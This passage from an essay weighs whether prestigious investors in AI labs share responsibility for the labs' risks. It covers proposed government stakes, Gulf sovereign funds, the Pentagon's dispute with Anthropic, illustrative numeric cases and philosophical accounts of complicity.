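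OpenAI's offer nearly isolates the name term, because the government would pay nothing. Whatever OpenAI's shareholders get in return for $42.6 billion must come from having the government or the public as a fellow shareholder. That could be protection from officials, public goodwill, or the satisfaction of sharing the gains.

The offer might also protect shareholders from a larger loss. If giving up 5% of the company lowers the chance of losing 50% by ten percentage points, they break even. But Altman first raised the idea more than a year before Sanders announced the bill, so the bill can't have been the original motive. News of the offer also came six days after OpenAI delayed the full release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, but the talks had begun long before, so the delay can't have been the original motive either.

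A 5% stake in a lab seems unlikely to stop the government from regulating it. The government already takes 21% of companies' profits in tax, and that has not stopped governments from regulating profitable companies. If a lab makes a taxable profit of $100, the government collects $21, and a 5% stake entitles it to another $3.95 of the remaining $79, raising its total interest to about $25.

This calculation may understate the effect. A lab that loses money pays little or no tax on profits, but its shares are valuable today, and once it is listed anyone can see their price. Officials like to point to a profit, and by July 2026 Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% since the government bought its stake. If the shares were held in children's accounts, parents would notice when a new safety rule made them fall.

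By the same calculation, Sanders's plan would raise the government's interest from $21 to $60.50. Zuckerman's objection should therefore apply to it more strongly, except that the plan also gives the public votes. The Nation (2026) argues that votes and board seats would let officials steer the companies from inside. The commission could then slow a lab down without a new law, but it would be cutting the fund that pays everyone's dividend, which is hard for a public body to do every year.

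A government stake could also expose the labs to more political pressure. CEPR, a left-leaning think tank, opposes giving Trump a stake on top of the power he already has over AI companies through regulation and military purchases. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, similarly worries about what Democrats might do with one.

The kind of protection also depends on whether all the labs take part. If the government owned 5% of every leading lab, it would lose little by punishing one of them, because most of that lab's customers would go to the others. It would lose much more from a safety law that slowed them all. Altman's version would therefore do little to protect OpenAI from an official with a grudge, but it might discourage the general rules that critics of the labs want. The American Action Forum, a free-market group, adds that a government shareholder would tend to protect the dominant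 companies from new competitors.

### Gulf money and the direction of respectability

In July 2025, *Wired* published a memo in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff that the company would seek investment from Gulf states. This was a change of policy. In 2024, Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers when FTX's bankruptcy estate was selling its Anthropic shares, although a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, bought a large block.

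Amodei wrote that the Gulf had $100 billion or more to invest and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. He accepted that the investments would enrich authoritarian governments and called this "a real downside". If he was right about the money, other investors could not have fully replaced the Gulf funds in 2025. But he was justifying an unpopular decision to his own staff, which gave him a reason to stress how much the company needed the money.

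Amodei planned to limit the funds to purely financial investments, which would give them no control. He still worried that an implicit promise to invest in future rounds would give them "soft power" and make it harder for Anthropic to refuse their other requests. In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's model of financing risk, a backer is valuable when everyone believes that it will keep investing. That belief also gives the backer influence. A lab that expects several billion dollars from a state next year will think carefully before criticising it, even if the state's fund has no votes.

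Gulf funds have since bought into all three leading independent labs. The Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's Series F in September 2025, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, helped lead the Series G in February 2026. MGX first invested in OpenAI in 2024 and bought more shares in October 2025. Both funds also joined xAI's $20 billion round in January 2026, and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, contributed $3 billion of that round.

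An investor that backs all three labs gives none of them much advantage over the others. MGX might still help with access, since it was one of OpenAI's partners in Stargate, the data centre project that Trump announced at the White House in January 2025.

These funds probably do little to make a lab look respectable, and may make it look less so. Amodei expected critics to accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy, so he evidently saw the Gulf states' reputation as a drawback. The states may gain more from the association. A government that critics know mainly for jailing dissidents can present itself as a partner in the world's most advanced technology, much as some governments have used football clubs to improve their image. In October 2018, after Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, Altman suspended his role as an adviser to Neom, a planned Saudi city. He presumably thought that staying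 would lend the project his good name or damage his reputation.

This matters for the replaceability argument because the lab is lending its reputation to the investor, rather than the reverse. A Gulf fund may be right that its money was replaceable and that its name did nothing for the lab, but the lab still has to answer for how its own name benefits the fund's owners.

Comparing rival offers, as Hsu did for start-ups, could help show whether a state fund lends respectability to a lab or gains it from the lab. A fund that offers more than anyone else for the same shares may be paying extra for prestige or for access to the technology. Singapore's GIC is a more plausible source of respectability than the Gulf funds, because it is known for careful investing and its government is less controversial in the United States.

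### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract that prohibited the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

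Few private companies have had more eminent backers than Anthropic, whose shareholders at the time included Amazon, Google, GIC and MGX, but these investors did not prevent the designation.

They may still have limited it. On 27 February, Hegseth had threatened to bar every company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. That would have included Amazon and Google, whose cloud services Anthropic and the Pentagon both use. The restrictions that followed covered only the use of Claude in defence work. Officials may have realised how much the wider ban would hurt their own suppliers, but the law may also have given them no power to impose it. If Amazon's position did help, it was because the government depends on Amazon, not because of Amazon's prestige.

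Courts have since ruled differently on the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which it made under separate laws. In August, a federal judge in California found that one was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

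Anthropic's famous investors were of little use to it, and the protection it did get came from a judge. The appeals court's reasoning helps explain why the investors didn't help more. The majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing things the department considered necessary. An investor's stake is not evidence of whether Anthropic would do this. Some of the early investors may even have made the fear more credible, if officials associated them with the movement to slow AI down.

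The dispute did not deter other investors. Less than three months after the designation, Series H investors valued Anthropic at more than twice its February figure. The contract was small relative to Anthropic's revenue, so investors could treat its loss as minor and still worry about what the government might do next.

In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over concerns about misuse. Anthropic had to disable both until the department lifted the controls at the end of the month.

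OpenAI had better relations with the administration than Anthropic did, but it still had to restrict GPT-5.6 to selected partners at first. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model to the public in July after government leaders approved. The government delayed both labs' models, but it made a request to OpenAI and used legal force against Anthropic. OpenAI's better relations may explain the difference. Officials may also have thought Anthropic's models were more dangerous, or have learned from the events of June that a quiet request causes less trouble. The government wasn't a shareholder in either lab, so this comparison can't show what a public stake would have done.

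One company's bad year shows that a lab can have some of the world's best-known investors, including state funds friendly to Washington, and still face hostile action when it defies a senior official on something the official cares about. A single case can't prove that political cover doesn't exist, but if such investors do help, they are more likely to help with decisions that nobody in government feels strongly about.

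### Public distrust

Famous investors have not made the American public comfortable with AI either. Between 2021 and 2025, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and several sovereign wealth funds put tens of billions of dollars into the labs. Over the same period, the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37% to 50%, according to Pew Research Center surveys.

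Distrust might have grown even more without these investors, and Pew asked about AI in general rather than particular labs. But most respondents probably couldn't name any shareholder in Anthropic, so investors' names probably have almost no effect on most of the public.

Politicians know who the labs' investors are, and many are unimpressed. At a Senate hearing in June 2026, the Republican John Kennedy said of the leaders of AI companies, "I trust them like I trust the rest-stop bathroom." When voters share his distrust, a politician loses little by restricting a lab, however respectable its owners. A yearly payment from an AI fund would give those voters a personal reason to oppose the restrictions, so Zuckerman's concern about public stakes deserves more attention than the prestige of private ones.

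## Whether the name effect defeats the replaceability defence

A respected investor's name seems to sway some people and not others. It takes several steps to get from there to the conclusion that the investor has done harm:

1. Some people help a lab because this investor backs it.
2. They would not have helped if the likeliest replacement had backed it instead.
3. Their help makes the lab more dangerous.
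4. An investor answers for the foreseeable effects of lending a name, even when those effects depend on what other people choose to do.
5. So the investor has done some harm, and the fact that others would have supplied the money does not excuse it.

The AngelList experiments support step 1 for job seekers but hardly at all for experienced investors. Steps 2 and 3 depend on facts that differ from lab to lab, and step 4 is a moral claim that some people reject.

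Jonathan Glover noticed a similar gap in the replaceability argument. One vote for a party that always loses seems to make no difference, but it can make some, because voters who see others giving up on the party may give up too. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a page of notes on Glover, calls this a spiral. A famous investor's purchase could start an upward spiral by leading others to invest.

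### Two invented cases

Neither of these cases describes a real investor, and the percentages are made up.

In the early case, an investor known for caring about AI safety puts $100 million into a new lab. Others would have supplied 98% of that sum, so the investor's money adds $2 million. Other funders then put in $400 million. They would have invested 90% of this without the investor's name, so the name adds $40 million.

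In the late case, a famous fund puts $1 billion into a well-known lab. Other investors would have supplied 99% of that, so the fund's money adds $10 million. The fund's name attracts another $200 million, but 98% of that would have come anyway, so the name adds $4 million.

An early investor who defends only their money therefore leaves out 20 times as much as they defend. The late investor's money matters more than their name. This table shows how much the name adds when we change only the share of the other funders' money that would have come anyway.

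| Share that would have come anyway | Early case (the stake adds $2 million) | Late case (the stake adds $10 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $80 million | $40 million |
| 90% | $40 million | $20 million |
| 95% | $20 million | $10 million |
| 98% | $8 million | $4 million |
| 99.5% | $2 million | $1 million |

The name adds more than the stake unless the share reaches 99.5% in the early case or 95% in the late case. Mistakes about how much money the name draws matter less. Halving the early investor's $400 million still leaves the name adding $20 million, and doubling the late investor's $200 million raises the name's contribution to only $8 million. Nobody has measured the share for any AI lab, and few people could say whether 90% or 95% was the better guess, although using 95% instead of 90% halves the name's estimated contribution.

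Both cases count only money from other funders, which is where the evidence for a name effect is weakest. Counting recruits could lead to the same result. Suppose the early investor's name attracts ten engineers who would each otherwise have wanted an extra $1 million to join. If a replacement's name would have attracted half of them, the investor's name is worth $5 million more to the lab than the replacement's, which exceeds the $2 million from the stake.

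The early investor adds $42 million in total to a lab that ends up with about $500 million. The late investor adds $14 million, about 0.02% of what Anthropic raised in its Series H. The late investor would be wrong to claim to make no difference, but a lab of that size would hardly notice it. A new lab that cannot yet afford the computers for its first large model would benefit much more from the same sum.

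A defender can also accept the $42 million figure and argue that the investor's donations outweigh it. If the early stake earns $500 million more than the investor would have made elsewhere, and the investor donates half of that to AI safety research, the donations are about six times what the investor added to the lab. The investment then does good overall unless an extra dollar at the lab does more than about six times as much harm as a dollar of safety research does good.

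MacAskill defends a similar trade for an engineer who joins an oil company and donates much of the salary. Carbon emissions harm everyone slightly, so if the engineer's choices lower total emissions, even the supposed victims gain. AI risk also falls on everyone. But MacAskill thinks the engineer is unlikely to raise emissions by taking the job, since someone else would have done the same work. An investor whose name brings in new money adds to the risk, so the donations have to offset that harm before they do any net good. They may also come too late, because a lab could build a dangerous model before its early investors can sell their shares.

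### When another name would have done

Defenders can apply the replaceability argument to names as well as money, and the argument is probably right for firms that lead a large round. But another investor's name is a full replacement only if it impresses the same people. If Sequoia had taken Jaan Tallinn's place in Anthropic's first round, other venture capitalists might have been more impressed, but engineers who worried about AI would have learned much less about whether the lab was careful.

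How much one investor's name matters also depends on how likely other possible backers are to accept. Suppose a new lab invites ten people with a reputation for caution, and will look trustworthy if at least one of them invests. If each of the other nine has a 20% chance of accepting, there is a 13% chance (0.8⁹) that they will all decline and the lab's image will depend on the tenth. If each has a 50% chance, that falls to 0.2%. An investor's name is therefore easier to replace when similar people often invest in labs.

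If all ten accept, together they make the lab look trustworthy, yet each can truthfully say that it would have looked trustworthy with only the other nine. Stewart describes the same problem in *Overdetermined Atrocities*, using a firing squad of eight soldiers. Each soldier can say that the prisoner would have died anyway, so if people are responsible only for what would not have happened without them, nobody is responsible for the death.

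Lepora and Goodin (2013) answer this in *On Complicity and Compromise*. They call a marksman's shot "potentially essential" because it would have been decisive if the other guns had jammed. They judge an act by what people could expect beforehand, and the more likely a wrong is to depend on the act, the more central they consider the act to that wrong. By that measure, an investor with a 13% chance of deciding whether a lab looks trustworthy bears more responsibility than one with a 0.2% chance, even if all ten end up investing.

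Tallinn conceded a similar weakness in his own defence. The replaceability argument works for each safety-minded investor separately only because the others are willing to invest.

### Endorsing the more careful lab

Some investors want their name to have an effect. They hope that endorsing a careful lab will draw money and talent away from careless ones.

Staying out of an industry can leave it to worse owners. In the early 2000s, human rights campaigners pressed the Canadian company Talisman to leave Sudan, where oil revenue was helping to fund a civil war. Talisman sold its stake to an Indian state-owned company that was less open to such pressure, and oil production continued.

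ImpactAlpha's *How impact investments in Anthropic can strengthen responsible innovation in tech* makes the hopeful case for the Ford Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation, three American charities that bought shares in Anthropic. It quotes Andrea Armeni of New York University, who called their presence "an important signal" and saw it as support for a company whose legal form lets directors weigh the public benefit against profit. The article reports that the holding was small and came without voting rights, and it gives no example of anyone who acted on the signal.

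Whether such an endorsement reduces risk depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. Suppose that every $1 million a careful lab spends creates one unit of risk, every $1 million a careless rival spends creates 1.5 units, and an investor's name brings the careful lab $40 million. If all of that money would otherwise have gone to the rival, the careful lab adds 40 units of risk and the rival creates 60 fewer, so the total falls by 20. If none of it would have, the total rises by 40. The endorsement lowers risk only if more than two thirds of the money would otherwise have gone to the rival.

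Because capital is abundant, investing in one lab is unlikely to deprive a careless rival of it. If other investors would replace whatever one investor withholds from a lab, they would also replace whatever the rival loses, and the rival would spend as much as before. A defender of the investment therefore can't claim both that it did no harm because capital is abundant and that it did good by depriving a rival of capital. An investment could more plausibly deprive a rival of talent, because leading AI researchers are much scarcer than capital.

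An endorsement might also attract people who make the careful lab safer. Kölbel and colleagues distinguish between investors who change how much a company does and investors who change how well it does it. For a solar panel maker, selling 10% more panels is as useful as saving 10% more carbon with each panel. For an AI lab, doing more can add risk while doing it better reduces risk. Suppose a lab was going to spend $500 million, creating 500 units of risk, and a respected investor's name brings in another $40 million. If the name also attracts staff who make all of the lab's work 10% safer, the total risk falls to 486 units, but if they make it only 5% safer, the total rises to 513.

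Nobody can measure AI risk this precisely, so investors must rely on judgement, and investors with good intentions tend to be optimistic. Heeb, Kölbel and Weder (2025), in *Beliefs About the Climate Impact of Green Investing*, asked ordinary investors and academic experts how much good a €10,000 green investment does. The median investor thought it would offset 10% of an average person's carbon footprint. The median expert said 2%, and the experts' most common answer was zero.

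Shareholders can also ask a company to behave better. Kölbel and colleagues cite five studies in which companies met between 18% and 60% of investors' requests on environmental, social and governance matters. Companies agree more readily to cheap reforms than to expensive ones, so a lab might publish a safety report when a shareholder asks for one but refuse to delay a profitable model. This influence works even if the public doesn't know who the shareholder is, so it can't justify letting the lab benefit from the shareholder's name.

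### Investing without approving

A forum commenter thought Wei Dai could have bought the shares and told everyone that the purchase was not an endorsement.

In theory, a disclaimer can work. If a foundation that usually prefers responsible labs convinces people that it bought these shares only for the return, its purchase is no longer evidence of whether the lab is responsible.

But investors have reasons to keep quiet. Another commenter in the same discussion claimed that companies implicitly ask investors not to criticise them and, at the very least, exclude those who do from later funding rounds. The commenter gave no examples, but a lab with several times more offers than it needs loses very little by leaving out a critic.

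Owning shares also gives investors a financial reason not to criticise the lab. An investor with a $100 million stake loses $5 million by helping to pass a safety law that lowers the lab's value by 5%. Investors who plan to give their profits away have much the same incentive, because a lower share price leaves them less to donate. Safety organisations that expect those donations may also become more cautious about criticising the lab.

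Not everyone stays silent under these pressures. Tallinn publicly criticised the labs he had funded, but two years after investing in Anthropic, which was too late to affect an engineer's decision to join in the first year.

Even a frank disclaimer may reach only some of the people who see the name. If it reaches a quarter of them and completely changes their minds, the early investor's name still adds $30 million instead of $40 million. A disclaimer is therefore most likely to work if the lab includes it in the announcement of the investment, and the investor could make this a condition of investing. Investors can also protect their freedom to speak by deciding at the start to stay out of later rounds, because the lab then can't pressure them by withholding an invitation. Publicly supporting a law that would lower the value of their own shares would be more convincing than a statement, because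 they would risk losing money.

A simpler option is to invest anonymously. The lab and its regulators would need to know who owned the shares, but recruits and other funders would not. The original replaceability argument would then apply, because the investor would be providing only money. Offering to invest anonymously would also be a good test of whether the lab values the investor's name. If the lab accepts on the same terms, the name was probably worth little, but if it asks for a higher price or loses interest, the name was part of the deal.

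The philosopher Alida Liberman asks when people may support something for its good features while opposing its bad ones, as voters do with flawed candidates. Liberman (2019), in *But I Voted for Him for Other Reasons!*, sets three conditions:

- The good and bad features must be separable in the eyes of society.
- The good must clearly outweigh the bad.
- There must be no reasonable way to support the same good without the bad.

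The endorser must also oppose the bad features and do their best to stop others from misreading the endorsement. An investor with no opinion on the lab's dangers can't use this defence.

A disclaimer may not separate an investment from the endorsement it signals, because society decides what a symbol means. A Buddhist temple in Berlin that displays a swastika will remind people of the Nazis, whatever the temple intends. When an ordinary fund buys shares, most people assume it expects a profit, so the fund has little to disclaim. When a philanthropist known for AI safety buys into a lab, people may take it as approval even if the philanthropist denies it.

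An investor who admires a lab's safety research could fund similar research at a university or charity that doesn't build frontier models. To justify investing in the lab instead, they would have to show that the work needs access to those models, or that the lab does it far better than anyone else.

Liberman intends these conditions for endorsements with no serious consequences. When the consequences are serious and obvious, they determine whether the endorsement is justified. So her doctrine can't excuse the early investor, whose name brings in $40 million, but it might excuse a late investor whose name has almost no effect.

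### Answering for other people's choices

An investor might object that the engineers freely chose to join the lab and the other funders freely chose to fund it, so the investor isn't responsible for their decisions.

Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, replies that accomplices normally contribute to a wrong through someone else's free choice. Someone who hires a hitman causes a death through the hitman's free choice. The hitman answers for the killing, and the person who hired him answers for contributing to it. Holding one responsible does not let the other off. In the same way, an engineer who builds a dangerous model answers for building it, and an investor whose name persuaded the engineer to join answers for contributing to it.

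The comparison is limited because everyone agrees that murder is wrong, while a lab's defenders deny that building frontier models is. An investor can be complicit only if the lab is doing something wrong, so the case against the investor can be no stronger than the case against the lab.

The number of decisions between the investment and the harm also matters. An engineer who joins because of an investor still has to speed up the research, and the lab has to release the resulting model. Lepora and Goodin think responsibility shrinks as the number of later decisions grows, since each makes the harm less certain. If harm depends on three further decisions, each with even odds of leading to it, its chance is one in eight. An investor who has already counted that lower chance when estimating the harm shouldn't discount the harm again because other people made the decisions.

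Gardner is also stricter than most defenders about what replaceability can excuse. If an arms dealer says that somebody else would have sold the weapons, Gardner answers that preventing those sales does not cancel the dealer's own. It can justify them only if the dealer made them in order to prevent the others. By this standard, a fund that invests for the return can't excuse itself by pointing to the funds it displaced, even if it is right that they would have invested instead. Tallinn can at least offer the excuse, because his stated aim was to displace careless investors.

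An investor's motives should matter even to consequentialists, because motives help to predict later behaviour. Someone who bought a stake to keep out careless investors is more likely to object when the lab becomes careless. Consequentialists will still find it strange to judge the purchase itself by its motive, since two investors who buy the same stake with the same results have changed the world equally.

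A related question is whether investors must want their names to attract people, or only expect it. Elon Musk offered to telephone recruits who were hesitating about OpenAI, so he plainly wanted to attract them. A pension fund may have no interest in recruitment but know that the lab will announce its investment. For Lepora and Goodin, knowingly contributing to a wrong is enough for complicity. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their book, gives their formula for blame:

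*blame = (responsibility × badness of the wrong × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)*

"Responsibility" in the formula depends on whether people acted voluntarily and knew what they were contributing to. A pension fund that doesn't share the lab's purposes scores zero on the second half of the formula but may still score above zero on the first. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint scores zero on both halves because the act was not voluntary, a defence that investors can rarely use.

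### When a name changes nothing

Some philosophers think lending support can be wrong even if it has no effect. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for wrongs in which they intentionally take part, whether or not they make a difference. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a blog post about a talk on the book, describes his example of the Allied bombing of Dresden in the Second World War. About 1,000 planes took part, and just as many people would have died with 999. Kutz thinks each airman was accountable for what they did together, even though each could say that he made no difference.

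The post applies this to shareholders, arguing that people who choose to buy shares in a company whose negligence kills people have a moral problem even if they had no reason to know about the negligence. That would make almost anyone with a pension accountable for something. *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing* (Lawson, 2013) more reasonably requires that people knowingly take part. That condition would excuse savers who don't know what their pension fund owns, but could still hold accountable a venture firm that wants only a profit and knows what the lab is building.

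Lepora and Goodin disagree with Kutz about acts that could not have had any effect. *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a short summary of their book, treats such acts as less than complicity. They can include condoning a wrong (forgiving it), conniving at it (tacitly going along with it) and consorting with the wrongdoer. Any of these becomes complicity if it encourages further wrongs. Suppose a lab breaks a safety promise and its most respected investor publicly forgives it. The forgiveness did not cause that breach, but the lab has learned that it can break the next promise without losing that investor's support.

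Since a potential effect is enough, Lepora and Goodin's theory covers a great many investors. *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, a review of their book, stresses their call for people to recognise early when they have "a case to answer". Someone with a case to answer may still have acted rightly. Oskar Schindler consorted with Nazis and contributed to their war effort, but he had an excellent answer because he was protecting Jews from the Holocaust.

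Consequentialists would reply that an endorsement with no effects leaves nobody worse off, so the only remaining concern is the investor's own moral purity. They can still explain why such endorsements seem wrong. Investors can't know in advance whether their names will sway anyone, so a rule against endorsing reckless companies may prevent harm overall, even if many of the endorsements it forbids would have been harmless. Gardner accepts a similar argument for a rule against helping wrongdoers, though he thinks complicity involves more than the risk of making a difference.

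The two sides rarely need to settle this to judge a prestigious investor. A purchase that nobody knows about lends the lab no prestige. Once the purchase is public, the investor's name could sway someone, which gives both sides a reason to object. They disagree mainly about public endorsements that are certain to sway nobody, and it is hard to be certain of that when the investor is famous.

The same dispute arises about refusing to invest. In *Symbolic protest and calculated silence*, Hill (1991) asks whether protest is worth making when it will change nothing. Some people feel they can't stand silently by, while others suspect the protester of a self-righteous wish to look pure. Wei Dai's refusal fits neither description very well, because he kept it private at first.

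A public refusal to invest might have an effect. Kölbel and colleagues treat stigma as the counterpart of endorsement, since investors who publicly exclude a company may put off its customers or recruits. The evidence for stigma is even weaker than for endorsement, as they found no studies showing that exclusion had stigmatised a company. They mention Desmond Tutu's view that American disinvestment from South Africa strengthened the struggle against apartheid, but that was a large campaign rather than one investor's decision.

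*The Impact of Sustainable Investing* similarly finds that shareholders gain influence gradually, as different groups build on each other's efforts. This suggests that one person who quietly declines to invest will achieve almost nothing. If several of the people Anthropic invited in 2021 had declined together and published their reasons, engineers considering a job there could have weighed those reasons against Tallinn's decision to invest.
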